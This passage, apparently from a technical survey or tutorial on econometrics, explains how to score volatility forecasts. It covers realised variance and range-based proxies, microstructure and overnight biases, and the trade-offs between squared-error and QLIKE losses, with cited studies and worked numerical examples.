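Suppose the log price follows a Brownian motion, a continuous random path with independent normal steps, with no drift and a constant variance $\sigma^2$ per day. The squared daily return then has an error variance of $2\sigma^4$. Now split the day into $m$ equal intervals. Each short return has a variance of $\sigma^2/m$, and realised variance adds up $m$ independent errors, so

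$$\mathrm{Var}(RV) = m \times 2\left(\frac{\sigma^2}{m}\right)^2 = \frac{2\sigma^4}{m}$$

A US stock trading day lasts six and a half hours, which is 13 half-hour intervals or 78 five-minute ones. The error variance falls to $0.15\sigma^4$ with half-hour returns and $0.026\sigma^4$ with five-minute returns.

The daily range needs only the day's highest and lowest price, which are available for many assets that have no affordable intraday data. For a Brownian motion without drift, the expected squared range is $4\log 2$, or about 2.77, times the variance of the return. The proxy therefore divides by that number:

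$$\hat\sigma_t^2 = \frac{(\log H_t - \log L_t)^2}{4\log 2}$$

Its error variance is about $0.41\sigma^4$, the same as realised variance from five returns a day. The range beats the squared return because a price that swings widely and comes back to where it started has a return of zero but a large range. (The noise variance of 0.103 that Andersen and Bollerslev reported for the range in their simulated mark market is less than half of what this formula gives there, 0.23, so five returns is probably the safer equivalent.)

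The scaling factor assumes a continuous path with no drift, but volatility need not be constant. A busy opening and a quiet lunchtime change how fast the price moves along its path, but not the highest and lowest points it reaches.

De Vilder and Visser (2008), in *Ranking and Combining Volatility Proxies for Garch and Stochastic Volatility Models*, compared proxies on 4,575 trading days of S&P 500 futures from 1988 to 2006. The log of each proxy is the log of the true volatility plus an error. The true volatility contributes the same variance to every log proxy, so they could find the least noisy proxy without observing the errors, by choosing the one with the smallest variance. They first divided each proxy by a volatility forecast to reduce the variance that all the proxies share.

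| Proxy for daily volatility | Variance of its log |
|---|---|
| Absolute daily return | 0.611 |
| Daily range | 0.161 |
| Realised volatility, 30-minute returns | 0.117 |
| Realised volatility, 10-minute returns | 0.080 |
| Realised volatility, 5-minute returns | 0.064 |
| Sum of the ranges of 10-minute intervals | 0.047 |
| Chosen combination of three sums | 0.038 |

The range is less noisy than the daily return but noisier than half-hourly realised volatility, as the formulas predict. The chosen combination multiplies powers of the summed highs, summed lows and summed absolute returns over ten-minute intervals. It is at least 40% less noisy than five-minute realised volatility. The reduction could be larger because the figures still include the part shared by all the proxies. De Vilder and Visser preferred this combination for its simplicity, since combining 21 proxies lowered the figure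 only to 0.037.

This ranking ignores bias, since a proxy that was always half the true volatility would have no noise by this measure. Before using the combination in a forecast comparison, a researcher would have to rescale it so that its square matches the squared return on average. That works only if the right scaling factor stays the same over time.

### The best forecast under each proxy

Less noise also means less bias from losses that are not proxy-robust. Patton worked out the best forecast, as a multiple of the true variance, for each loss and proxy under constant volatility:

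| Loss | Squared return | Daily range | RV, 13 returns | RV, 78 returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSE on variances, QLIKE | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| MAE | 0.45 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| MSE on volatilities | 0.64 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| MSE on logs | 0.28 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| Proportional squared error | 3.00 | 1.41 | 1.15 | 1.03 |

The MAE values rise towards 1 because a sum of many squared returns has a nearly symmetric distribution, so its median is close to its mean. The values for proportional squared error equal one plus the proxy's error variance in units of $\sigma^4$, for example $1 + 2/13 = 1.15$.

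With the range as the proxy, MAE favours a forecast that is 17% too low, a bias larger than the gap between many competing models. The choice of loss appears to matter little with five-minute data (last column), but even that result assumes that volatility is constant.

### Precise measurement of an unpredictable target

Patton and Sheppard dropped the assumption of constant volatility and simulated three markets second by second. In two of them, volatility varied slowly, and nearly all the best forecasts differed from the constant-volatility values only in the second decimal place.

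The last simulated market follows a two-factor model. Its volatility depends on one very persistent component and another that loses half its effect in about half a day, so volatility can rise sharply and subside within a day or two. Economists designed the model to reproduce the jump-like moves in real data without including jumps.

| Loss, two-factor market | Squared return | Daily range | RV, 13 returns | RV, 78 returns |
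|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | 0.17 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| MSE on volatilities | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| MSE on logs | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.41 |
| Proportional squared error | 20.60 | 9.79 | 9.03 | 6.70 |

With five-minute data, the best forecast under MAE is still only 0.35 times the expected variance. This is a larger bias than with squared daily returns under constant volatility, which give a best forecast of 0.45 times the expected variance.

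As in the central bank example, nobody can know the day's integrated variance the evening before, so MAE favours a forecast of its median, however well the researcher measures the variance afterwards. In the two-factor market, most days are calm and a few are extremely turbulent, so the median is far below the mean.

In the last row of the table, the best forecast under proportional squared error is 6.70. This forecast equals the proxy's mean square divided by its mean, so the standard deviation of the five-minute realised variance is about 2.4 times its mean. A lognormal variable with that much spread has a median of 39% of its mean, close to the simulated 0.35. Measurement error from using 78 returns instead of infinitely many accounts for very little of this spread.

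The two-factor market is probably an extreme case. In the foundation-model study of 50 assets, one-day errors in log volatility had a variance of about 0.08, or 0.32 for log variance. If those errors are normal, the median variance is about 15% below the mean, so MAE against five-minute realised variance would favour forecasts that are too low by about that much. With squared returns and constant volatility, it would favour forecasts about 55% too low. Five-minute data therefore reduce this bias a lot, but MSE on variances and QLIKE are still the safer losses.

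### Bid–ask bounce, stale prices and bad data

MSE and QLIKE avoid these biases only if the proxy itself is unbiased. For realised variance, that depends on the correlation between short returns. The squared daily return expands into

$$r_t^2 = \left(\sum_{i=1}^{m} r_{t,i}\right)^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{m} r_{t,i}^2 + 2\sum_{i<j} r_{t,i}\,r_{t,j}$$

Realised variance keeps the sum of squared short returns from the squared daily return and drops the cross products. This only removes noise if short returns are uncorrelated, because the cross products then average zero, but it creates a bias if the returns are correlated.

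The best-known source of correlation is bid–ask bounce. Buyers pay slightly more than sellers receive, so the recorded price hops between the two levels even when the asset's value has not changed. A hop up tends to precede a hop down, which makes neighbouring returns negatively correlated and realised variance too high. If each recorded price misses the asset's value by an independent error with variance $\omega^2$, then

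$$E(RV) = \sigma^2 + 2m\omega^2$$

Suppose the daily volatility is 1% and each trade takes place 0.02% above or below the asset's value. The formulas give:

| Interval | Returns per day | Standard deviation of the noise | Bias from the bounce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole day | 1 | 141% of the variance | 0.1% |
| 30 minutes | 13 | 39% | 1% |
| 5 minutes | 78 | 16% | 6% |
| 1 minute | 390 | 7% | 31% |
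| 1 second | 23,400 | 1% | 1,872% |

The noise column leaves out the extra noise from the bounce itself. At one-second intervals, realised variance is very precise but almost 20 times too large. The bounce adds a roughly fixed amount each day, so the relative bias is largest on calm days and for illiquid assets, which have wide gaps between buying and selling prices. Such a proxy favours forecasts that are too high in quiet periods.

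Stale prices cause the opposite error. Many stock indices are computed from the latest trade in each of hundreds of companies, some of which last traded minutes ago, so news enters the index gradually. This makes neighbouring index returns positively correlated, which makes realised variance too low at short intervals. De Vilder and Visser cite the absence of this effect as an advantage of using index futures instead of the index itself.

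Thin trading also makes the range too small, because a few trades will usually miss the true high and low. Even for a Brownian motion recorded every five minutes instead of continuously, the scaled squared range underestimates the variance by about 15% on average.

Some estimators add terms that realised variance omits. The realised kernel adds the products of nearby returns, with weights that decline as the returns get further apart. The negative products created by bid-ask bounce then cancel most of the bias, so researchers can use returns over a second or so. However, the formulas are more complicated, and researchers have to choose how quickly the weights decline.

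Recording errors can also inflate realised variance. If a misprint puts one five-minute price 1% too high, it produces a return of about +1% followed by one of about −1%, which together add about 2 to realised variance. On a day with a true variance of 1, this roughly triples the measurement.

### Jumps

A price jump adds its square to both realised variance and the variance of the day's return. Realised variance is therefore the right proxy for conditional variance whether or not the price jumps, but when it does, realised variance overstates integrated variance, which excludes jumps.

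Other measures estimate only the integrated variance, which excludes jumps. Bipower variation, for example, multiplies each absolute return by its neighbour, so a single huge return has little effect because it is multiplied by an ordinary one. Researchers need such measures to separate continuous price movements from jumps, but as proxies for the variance of the return, they are too low whenever jumps matter. If jumps supply 10% of an asset's variance, scoring against bipower variation favours forecasts about 10% too low.

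The scaled squared range captures only part of a jump's contribution to the day's variance. If a jump of size $J$ is much larger than the day's other price moves, the range is about $J$, so the scaled squared range is about $J^2/2.77$, or $0.36J^2$. This is a reason to be cautious about range-based scores for individual stocks, which often jump on company news.

### Overnight returns and a proxy that is 20% too low

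A larger bias can come from the hours when the market is closed. Models such as GARCH usually use returns from one day's close to the next, which include overnight price changes, while realised variance for stocks usually covers only trading hours.

Suppose the variance from close to close is 1 every day and 20% of it arises overnight. Realised variance from 78 five-minute returns then averages 0.8. The expected scores against it, for several constant forecasts, are:

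| Forecast | Expected MSE | Expected QLIKE |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the true variance) | 0.056 | 0.800 |
| 0.8 | 0.016 | 0.777 |
| 0.65 | 0.039 | 0.800 |
| 0.6 | 0.056 | 0.823 |

A forecast of 0.8 scores best under both losses because 0.8 is the mean of the proxy. Under MSE, the correct forecast ties with one that is 40% too low, and under QLIKE it ties with one that is 35% too low.

The precision of the proxy makes this worse. The forecast of 0.8 has a lower MSE than the correct forecast in about 96% of five-day samples. With squared close-to-close returns, which are noisy but unbiased, the correct forecast would have the lower MSE in 95% of samples once they were about 540 days long.

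The cleanest solution is to forecast the variance of the trading day and score it against trading-hours data. A researcher who needs the close-to-close variance can add the squared overnight return to realised variance. The sum is much noisier than realised variance alone, but its error variance in the example is about 0.10, a twentieth of that of the squared daily return. Hansen and Lunde (2005) studied how best to weight the two parts.

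A simpler fix is to multiply realised variance by a constant, here 1.25, estimated from earlier data. This gets the average right, but the overnight share of variance is not constant. Many companies announce earnings after the close, on dates investors know in advance, and on those nights the scaled proxy would be far too low.

### Which sampling interval to use

The sampling interval that best balances noise against bias depends on how liquid the asset is. Formulas for this interval rely on assumptions about the noise, such as independence from the price. Liu, Patton and Sheppard (2013), in *Does Anything Beat 5-Minute RV?*, avoided such assumptions by comparing almost 400 measures on real data. They covered 31 assets, including stocks, stock indices, exchange rates and interest rates, from 2000 to 2010. The measures used intervals from one second to 15 minutes, and many corrected for bid–ask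 bounce and similar effects.

They had to judge the measures without knowing the true variance, as anyone scoring forecasts must, and they solved the problem in a similar way. Their main yardstick was the squared open-to-close return, which is very noisy but barely affected by microstructure effects such as bid–ask bounce.

When Liu and colleagues took five-minute realised variance as the benchmark, they found little evidence that any other measure was more accurate. With a method that needs no benchmark, they found some evidence that more sophisticated measures were significantly better. They also put each measure into a HAR model to forecast up to 50 days ahead. In these forecasts, a truncated realised variance, which leaves out unusually large short returns, beat most other measures when computed at a low sampling frequency. In the published version, which covered over 400 measures, they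 again concluded that five-minute realised variance is difficult to beat significantly.

This is better evidence that the five-minute measure is good enough than that it is the best. The measure used to judge accuracy was so noisy that the test could easily miss moderate differences, and testing against hundreds of rivals requires strong evidence before declaring a winner. De Vilder and Visser's combination shows that less noisy proxies exist, at least for one very liquid market.

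Five-minute realised variance is usually accurate enough for scoring forecasts. Its error variance of $0.026\sigma^4$ is small next to the day's own unpredictability. Hattori (2019), in *Does 5-Minute RV Outperform Other Realized Measures in the Cryptocurrency Market?*, repeated the comparison of realised measures for Bitcoin and also found that the five-minute measure performs well.

A longer sampling interval is safer for less liquid assets. According to Patton and Sheppard, researchers generally believe that 30-minute prices are free of microstructure noise and that five-minute prices are not. Even with half-hourly returns, realised variance has 92% less error variance than the squared daily return, and Patton and Sheppard found that using it greatly improves tests of forecasts.

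### A public archive of realised measures

Computing these measures requires tick data, a record of every trade or quote, which is expensive and laborious to clean. For years many researchers used the Oxford-Man Institute's free library of daily realised measures, but it closed in mid-2022. Cipollini, Cruciani and colleagues (2026), in *VOLatility Archive for Realized Estimates (VOLARE)*, describe a free replacement that covers 40 US stocks from 2015, and exchange rates and futures from 2009.

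The archive offers realised variance at one- and five-minute intervals, the daily range, the realised kernel and several jump-robust measures. It also offers a subsampled five-minute measure, which averages the results from five time grids, each shifted by one minute. This uses more of the data while keeping the five-minute interval, so it reduces noise without adding bid-ask bounce.

For stocks, a filter removes any price that differs from the average of its neighbours by more than three standard deviations plus six cents. This removes between 0.04% and 0.49% of records on an average day, depending on the stock. The archive doesn't apply this filter to exchange rates and futures because it uses the midpoint between their buying and selling quotes, which also avoids most of the bid-ask bounce.

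Users need to check how much of the day each series covers. The stock measures include only trading hours, so scoring close-to-close GARCH forecasts against them would be subject to the overnight bias described above. Exchange rates trade around the clock on weekdays, and most of the futures do so apart from a one-hour break, so their measures cover nearly the whole day.

The archive's website can also fit models to any of its measures and score their forecasts by MSE and QLIKE. If the user picks a jump-robust measure, the scores measure how well the models forecast integrated variance rather than the variance of returns. The site fits HAR models to variances but its other family of models to volatilities, so a fair comparison of the two families would require a correction for squaring the volatility forecasts.

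### Truncated proxies for heavy-tailed returns

Some assets have such extreme returns that even an unbiased proxy can mislead for a long time. *Volatility prediction comparison via robust volatility proxies* (Wang, An and Zhu, 2021) proposes limiting the influence of extreme returns on the proxy, without changing the loss function, to make a wrong ranking of forecasts less likely in a short sample.

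Their simplest proxy is the squared return clipped at a threshold, $\min(r_t^2, c_t)$. The other two use the returns on day $t$ and the days just after it, with weights that decline over time, on the assumption that volatility changes slowly. One is a weighted average of clipped squared returns. They recommend the other, a Huber estimate, which behaves like an average for ordinary observations and like a median for extreme ones.

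Clipping the squared return at a threshold makes it a less noisy proxy for the variance but biases it downward. Suppose returns follow a t distribution with six degrees of freedom and the threshold is nine times the variance, so that clipping affects moves of more than three standard deviations, which occur on about 1% of days. Clipping then reduces the error variance of the squared return from $5\sigma^4$ to about $2.4\sigma^4$, but makes the proxy 6.5% too low on average. With normal returns, the same threshold makes the proxy only 0.5% too low. The bias is therefore largest for heavy-tailed assets, for which clipping is most useful.

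Wang and colleagues raise the clipping threshold with the square root of the number of test days. In a short test, a single extreme day could decide the comparison, so a low threshold is worth some bias. As the test gets longer, each extreme day has less effect on the average, so the threshold can rise until almost nothing is clipped. They prove that, with the right threshold, the average error of each proxy shrinks at the best attainable rate even if returns have no finite moments beyond the fourth.

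The proofs assume that a day's variance does not depend on earlier returns, which excludes GARCH, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. In a GARCH market, variance tends to drift back to its long-run level, so a proxy that averages over the following days is too low in turbulent periods and too high in calm ones, and it favours forecasts that vary too little. With the mark's GARCH parameters and Wang and colleagues' weights, an unclipped average would be about 8% too low on a day when the variance is twice its long-run level.

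Wang and colleagues tested the Huber proxy on daily Bitcoin returns from 2019 and 2020, a period with a one-day fall of more than 20%. They scored two kinds of forecast, a weighted average of past squared returns and a Huber version of that average, against both a plain forward-looking average and the Huber proxy. Over 691 days, the forecasts ranked the same under both proxies. Over rolling windows of 180 days, the ranking under MSE was steadier with the Huber proxy, and the gap between the forecasts under QLIKE was narrower. They took this as a sign that the Huber proxy is more reliable in short samples.

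Their full-sample figures suggest another possible reason for the narrower gap. For the forecasts with a 14-day half-life (the weight on past days halves every 14 days), they were:

| | Scored against the plain average | Scored against the Huber proxy |
|---|---|---|
| QLIKE, plain forecast | 0.804 | 0.584 |
| QLIKE, Huber forecast | 1.352 | 0.831 |
| Average ratio of proxy to plain forecast | 1.67 | 1.29 |
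| Average ratio of proxy to Huber forecast | 2.82 | 2.14 |

Relative to the same forecasts, the Huber proxy was on average about a quarter lower than the plain one, even with nearly two years of data. Both kinds of forecast were too low on average, especially the Huber forecast, and QLIKE penalises low forecasts heavily. Lowering the proxy therefore makes the Huber forecast look better, and some of the apparent stability may be bias. Bitcoin's true variance in those years is unknown, so the data cannot show which proxy was closer to it. Scoring the forecasts against both proxies, and reporting the average level of each, would at least show whether the result depends on the clipping.

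Whichever proxy Wang and colleagues used, the Huber forecast scored best under MSE and the plain forecast scored best under QLIKE. Most of this disagreement came from the level of the forecasts. When they multiplied each forecast by the constant that gave it the best score in the test period, the Huber forecast scored best under both losses.

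## Choosing between squared error and QLIKE

With an unbiased proxy and enough data, mean squared error (MSE) on variances and QLIKE both rank a perfect forecast first. They can still rank two imperfect forecasts in opposite orders, because they put different penalties on forecasts that are too low or too high, and on errors on calm or turbulent days. Since every real forecast is imperfect, the choice between them affects results.

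### A family of losses with one parameter

MSE and QLIKE belong to a family of proxy-robust losses that Patton derived, in which a single number $b$ sets the shape:

$$L(\hat\sigma^2, h; b) = \frac{(\hat\sigma^2)^{b+2} - h^{b+2}}{(b+1)(b+2)} - \frac{h^{b+1}(\hat\sigma^2 - h)}{b+1}$$

The formula is undefined at $b = -1$ and $b = -2$, so we use its limit at each. The limit is $h - \hat\sigma^2 + \hat\sigma^2\log(\hat\sigma^2/h)$ at $b = -1$ and the second version of QLIKE, $\hat\sigma^2/h - \log(\hat\sigma^2/h) - 1$, at $b = -2$. At $b = 0$ the formula gives half the squared error.

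The role of $b$ is easier to see if the loss is written as an integral:

$$L(\hat\sigma^2, h; b) = \int_h^{\hat\sigma^2} (\hat\sigma^2 - x)\,x^b\,dx$$

The loss is a sum over tiny steps between the forecast and the outcome. The step at each level $x$ adds the distance from $x$ to the outcome, multiplied by a weight $x^b$. When $b = 0$, every level has the same weight, so a forecast that is too low has the same loss as one that is too high by the same amount. When $b$ is negative, lower levels have more weight, so the forecast below the outcome has the larger loss. When $b$ is positive, the forecast above the outcome does.

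Patton proved that this family contains every proxy-robust loss that is homogeneous, meaning that multiplying the forecast and the proxy by the same constant only rescales the loss. Changing units therefore doesn't change how forecasts rank. For example, switching returns from percentages to decimals divides every variance by 10,000 and every MSE by 100 million, and leaves this version of QLIKE unchanged.

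Outside the family, changing the units can change which forecast wins. The loss $e^{-\hat\sigma^2} - e^{-h} + e^{-h}(\hat\sigma^2 - h)$ is proxy-robust but not homogeneous. If the true variance is 1 in squared percent, a forecast of 1.6 wins with a loss of 0.045, against 0.065 for a forecast of 0.5. If the same variances are expressed in decimals, the loss is almost exactly half the squared error, and the forecast equivalent to 0.5 squared percent wins.

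### A disagreement that has nothing to do with noise

The same two forecasts also separate MSE from QLIKE. Their squared errors are 0.25 and 0.36, so the forecast of 0.5 wins on MSE. Their QLIKE scores are 0.307 and 0.095, so the forecast of 1.6 wins by a wide margin. Here are the losses for several members of the family, with the formula's half squared error at $b = 0$:

| $b$ | Forecast 0.5 | Forecast 1.6 | Better forecast |
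|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.083 | 0.252 | 0.5 |
| 0 (MSE) | 0.125 | 0.180 | 0.5 |
| −1 | 0.193 | 0.130 | 1.6 |
| −2 (QLIKE) | 0.307 | 0.095 | 1.6 |
| −5 | 1.417 | 0.040 | 1.6 |

The ranking of the forecasts switches at about $b = -0.5$. Noise in an unbiased proxy would not change the expected differences in loss, so neither a better proxy nor a longer sample can settle the disagreement between squared error and QLIKE.

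A forecast of half the true variance has the same MSE loss as one that is 50% too high, but the same QLIKE loss as one that is 146% too high. QLIKE's asymmetry is mild for small errors, with a loss of 0.0058 for a forecast 10% too low and 0.0044 for one 10% too high.

### Calm days and turbulent days

MSE depends only on the difference $\hat\sigma^2 - h$, and QLIKE only on the ratio $\hat\sigma^2/h$. Patton showed that each is the only proxy-robust loss with that property. The same percentage error therefore gives the same QLIKE loss on any day, but a much larger MSE loss when volatility is high.

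MSE and QLIKE can rank the same two models differently. For example, a year might have 240 calm days with a variance of 0.64 and ten turbulent days with a variance of 6.25. Model A is exactly right on calm days and 20% too low on turbulent ones, while model B is exactly right on turbulent days and 20% too low on calm ones. Measured against the true variance, the squared errors add up to 15.6 for A and 3.9 for B, so B has the lower MSE despite being wrong on 240 of the 250 days. Under QLIKE, the totals are 0.27 for A and 6.4 for B, so A ranks first. A risk manager who cares mostly about crises might reasonably prefer MSE here.

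QLIKE is also less sensitive than squared error to a single crash, though a crash still affects it. If the forecast is 1 and the price falls by 10%, the squared error is 9,801, as much as a perfect forecaster would accumulate in about 4,900 ordinary days with normally distributed returns. The QLIKE is 94, as much as that forecaster would accumulate in about 74 such days.

The choice of loss affects statistical tests, which need the losses to have a finite variance. The 2006 version of Patton's paper gives sufficient conditions for the usual test of equal accuracy. With squared returns as the proxy, MSE requires returns to have a finite eighth moment (the expected value of the eighth power), while QLIKE requires only slightly more than the fourth. Student's t returns with six degrees of freedom have finite moments only below the sixth, so they meet the condition for QLIKE but not the one for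 MSE. A test based on MSE may still work on such returns, but its results are less reliable.

### Forecasts close to zero

QLIKE's weakness is that a forecast close to zero makes the ratio $\hat\sigma^2/h$ enormous. If the true variance is 1, a forecast of 0.01 has an expected loss 94 higher than a perfect forecast. Over 1,000 days, one such forecast adds 0.094 to the average loss, about as much as forecasting 60% too high every day.

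Some models cannot forecast a variance arbitrarily close to zero. After a long run of zero returns, a GARCH(1,1) forecast settles at $\omega/(1-\beta)$, which is 0.22 with the Deutschmark parameters, while a RiskMetrics forecast keeps falling toward zero. A linear regression such as HAR can even forecast a negative variance, for which QLIKE is undefined because of the logarithm. Patton's conditions for the test therefore require forecasts to stay above some positive number.

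Researchers usually replace extreme forecasts, for example with the smallest variance in the estimation window or with that window's average. The choice of replacement can affect QLIKE more than the difference between two good models. If the forecast of 0.01 came from a floor, raising the floor to 0.1 would cut the day's excess loss from 94 to 6.7. A study that uses QLIKE should therefore report its floor and how many forecasts the floor changed. The floor has much less effect on MSE, since forecasts of 0.01 and 0.1 have squared errors of 0.98 and 0.81.

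### The IBM test

Patton used five members of the family, with $b$ equal to 1, 0, −1, −2 and −5, to compare two forecasts of the variance of IBM shares. The forecasts were a 60-day rolling average and RiskMetrics, and the sample covered 2,500 days from 1994 to 2003. The proxies were the daily squared return and realised variance from 65-minute, 15-minute and 5-minute returns.

With 15-minute data, the t-statistic (the average difference in loss divided by its standard error) was −0.03 under MSE and 2.73 under QLIKE. Values beyond about 2 in either direction count as significant, and a positive value means the rolling average had a higher loss than RiskMetrics. Under QLIKE, RiskMetrics was significantly better at the 5% level with all three realised variances, and at the 10% level with squared returns. None of the other four losses gave a significant difference.

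The signs differ, but a t-statistic of −0.03 is no evidence for the rolling average. The test detected a difference under QLIKE but not under MSE. The evidence would be stronger if neighbouring values of $b$ had agreed. The four proxies are not independent confirmations because they measure the same days.

RiskMetrics's faster response is a likely reason for its lead. Suppose the true variance rises from 1 to 4 and stays there. Ten days later, the expected forecast is about 1.5 for the rolling average and 2.4 for RiskMetrics. Both are too low, and their QLIKE against the true variance is 0.69 for the rolling average and 0.16 for RiskMetrics. But RiskMetrics effectively averages fewer days, so it is noisier when volatility is steady.

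Regressions of the proxies on the forecasts rejected both methods as optimal, so theory did not guarantee that the losses would agree.

### When proxy-robust losses contradict each other

Reschenhofer, Mangat and Stark (2020), in *Volatility forecasts, proxies and loss functions*, object to the common practice of using only proxy-robust losses. They show that two such losses can produce completely contradictory rankings of the same forecasts. They use daily and high-frequency data, and they forecast with GARCH, HAR, several other regressions and nonparametric methods.

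They propose losses based on the likelihood of fat-tailed distributions instead: a t distribution for daily data and an F distribution for high-frequency data. These are not exactly proxy-robust, but they limit the influence of extreme days. The density of a t distribution with variance $h$ and $\nu$ degrees of freedom gives, apart from constants,

$$L(r_t^2, h) = \log h + (\nu + 1)\log\left(1 + \frac{r_t^2}{(\nu - 2)h}\right)$$

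If two variance forecasts are 1 and 0.5, in squared percentage points, on a day when the price moves by 10%, their QLIKE losses differ by 99. Under the t-based loss with six degrees of freedom, their losses differ by 4, and no return, however large, could make them differ by more than 4.2.

This loss requires an assumption about the distribution of returns. If it assumes a t-distribution with six degrees of freedom but returns are normal, the forecast that minimises expected loss is about 15% above the true variance. Reschenhofer and colleagues also allow squared errors on the logarithm of realised variance, which is closer to normal than realised variance. The best forecast is then too low, as with other squared errors on logs.

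Their criticism is correct as far as it goes, and anyone who reads "proxy-robust" as a promise of one correct ranking should take it seriously. But a new loss does not remove the contradiction, because it adds one more ranking that may differ from the others. Patton (2019), in *Comparing Possibly Misspecified Forecasts*, explains where the contradictions come from. All the losses that favour the true mean must agree on two forecasts if three conditions hold:

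- One forecaster has all the information that the other has, and more.
- Both use correctly specified models.
- Neither model contains errors in its estimated parameters.

If any condition fails, the ranking may depend on the loss. To see why the losses agree when the conditions hold, let forecast A be the true expected variance given its information, and let that information include everything used to make forecast B. Take any proxy-robust loss, written so that it is zero for a perfect forecast. The expected loss of B exceeds that of A by $E[L(A, B)]$, the expected loss of B if A were the outcome. This difference is never negative, so A's expected loss is no higher than B's under any of these losses.

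No similar result holds when each forecaster knows something the other doesn't. In the next example, analyst A knows when companies will make announcements, and analyst B knows which days will be unusually quiet. Each forecasts the correct average variance given what they know.

| | Quiet days (20%) | Ordinary days (60%) | Announcement days (20%) | MSE | QLIKE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True variance | 0.25 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
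| Analyst A | 0.81 | 0.81 | 2 | 0.084 | 0.111 |
| Analyst B | 0.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 0.150 | 0.040 |

Analyst A has the lower MSE and analyst B the lower QLIKE. Neither has made a mistake, and more data would not show that either loss is wrong. The choice between them depends on whether the user needs accurate forecasts for announcement days or for quiet days.

Patton found the same effect in forecasts of US inflation, which don't need a volatility proxy. Under squared error, the Federal Reserve staff's forecasts beat a survey of professional forecasters, which in turn beat a survey of consumers. The rankings switched under losses from the same class that penalise high or low forecasts more heavily.

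Real volatility models have estimated parameters and are at best approximately correct, so researchers should expect some disagreement between MSE and QLIKE. Advice on how to respond has become stricter. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (2009) recommended either announcing the loss in advance or naming the target, such as the mean, and then using any loss suited to it. It called Patton's family of losses a particularly attractive choice. Patton argues that naming the target is not enough and that forecasters need to know the specific loss. He also warns that averaging several scores can hide a model's real advantage under one of them. *Order-Sensitivity and Equivariance of Scoring Functions* (2017) adds that researchers should fix the loss before they look at the data, so that they cannot pick the one that gives the ranking they want.

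Another option is to check whether one forecast wins under every suitable loss, which *Generic Conditions for Forecast Dominance* (2018) calls dominance. As the integral above shows, every proxy-robust loss adds up penalties over levels $x$, and the losses differ only in how they weight the levels. At a given level, the penalty is $|\hat\sigma^2 - x|$ if $x$ lies between the forecast and the outcome, and zero otherwise. If one model has the lower average penalty at every level, it wins under MSE, QLIKE and every other proxy-robust loss. If the two models' average penalties cross when plotted against $x$, the plot shows at which levels of variance each model is better. *Comparing Predictive Accuracy in the Presence of a Loss Function Shape Parameter* (Barendse and Patton, 2021) gives a method for testing with a loss that has a shape parameter, as $b$ is here.

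### Does QLIKE favour high forecasts?

*Predicting Realized Variance Out of Sample*, posted in June 2025, incorrectly claims that QLIKE's asymmetry makes it favour forecasts that are too high. The study covers 1,078 companies that belonged to the S&P 500 at some time between 1993 and 2019. It uses models estimated on the most recent 250 days to forecast each company's realised variance for the next day. It does not test the claim about QLIKE directly, but its results are relevant to it.

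The five methods are HAR, a rolling average of squared daily returns, a LASSO regression (which selects a few of about 6,000 possible predictors), HAR with three factors common to all companies, and an average of the models' forecasts. The table gives each method's QLIKE for an average company and its average forecast, in decimals. Realised variance averaged about 0.00045 to 0.00057, depending on how the study averages it. The last two columns come from a trading test discussed below.

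| Model | QLIKE | Average variance forecast | Average daily return from options | Daily Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAR | 0.26 | 0.0004 | 1.39% | 0.63 |
| LASSO | 0.34 | 0.0004 | 1.18% | 0.57 |
| Rolling average | 0.64 | 0.0004 | 1.43% | 0.58 |
| Average of forecasts | 1.63 | 0.0010 | 1.95% | 0.79 |
| HAR with common factors | 3.19 | 0.0015 | 2.06% | 0.80 |

The two methods with by far the highest forecasts have the worst QLIKE scores, which is the opposite of what the claim would suggest. Their scores are also puzzlingly bad. A forecast three times too high has a QLIKE of only 0.43, and a forecast would have to be about 65 times too high to reach 3.19. Some forecasts close to zero could explain this. So could dividing the forecast by the outcome instead of the outcome by the forecast, which would penalise high forecasts most. The table is therefore weak evidence about QLIKE either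 way.

In theory, QLIKE does not favor any other forecast over a correct one, but it can favor forecasts that are too high on average when they contain random errors. Suppose the errors in a model's log variance forecasts are normally distributed with a constant mean and a standard deviation of 0.3, and the researcher can multiply all the forecasts by a constant. The best constant under QLIKE makes the forecasts about 9% too high on average, while the best constant under MSE makes them about 9% too low. QLIKE penalizes forecasts that are too low more heavily than those that are too high by the same factor, and MSE does the opposite, so it would be unfair to call only one of them biased.

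### Losses taken from a known use

The choice is easier for someone who knows what the forecast is for. Consider an investor who puts a share $w = \mu/(\gamma h)$ of their wealth into an asset, where $\mu$ is its expected return above the interest rate and $\gamma$ measures the investor's dislike of risk. The benefit is $w\mu - \frac{\gamma}{2}w^2\sigma^2$, and it falls short of the best possible by

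$$\frac{\mu^2}{2\gamma}\left(\frac{\sigma^2}{h^2} - \frac{2}{h} + \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

Apart from the constant in front, this is twice the family's loss with $b = -3$. It is proxy-robust and penalizes low forecasts more heavily than QLIKE does. If the true variance is 1, a forecast of 1.6 gives the investor 86% of the possible benefit. A forecast of 0.5 gives no benefit, because the investor holds twice as much of the asset as they should.

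For other uses, the true variance is the wrong input. Patton mentions two studies from 1993 that scored forecasts by the utility of a portfolio's returns and by the profits of option trading, and notes that the best forecast under such losses will not generally be the true conditional variance. Two cases show why:

- A bank sets its daily loss limit at 2.33 times the forecast volatility, which a normal return would exceed on one day in 100. If returns follow a t distribution with six degrees of freedom, the bank needs a variance forecast 22% above the truth to hit that target. The higher forecast makes up for the wrong assumption about the distribution.
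- A trader wants to price a straddle, a pair of options that together pay the size of the day's price move in either direction. The expected payoff is proportional to the average volatility, which is 1.65% in the central bank example, so using the square root of the true conditional variance, 1.86%, would overprice the straddle by about 12%.

The bank and the trader are both right to prefer another forecast to the true variance, and a proxy-robust loss would mislead them. But a loss based on the user's application evaluates the whole procedure, including the bank's multiplier or the trader's pricing formula, and a forecast that scores better in one application may score worse in another.

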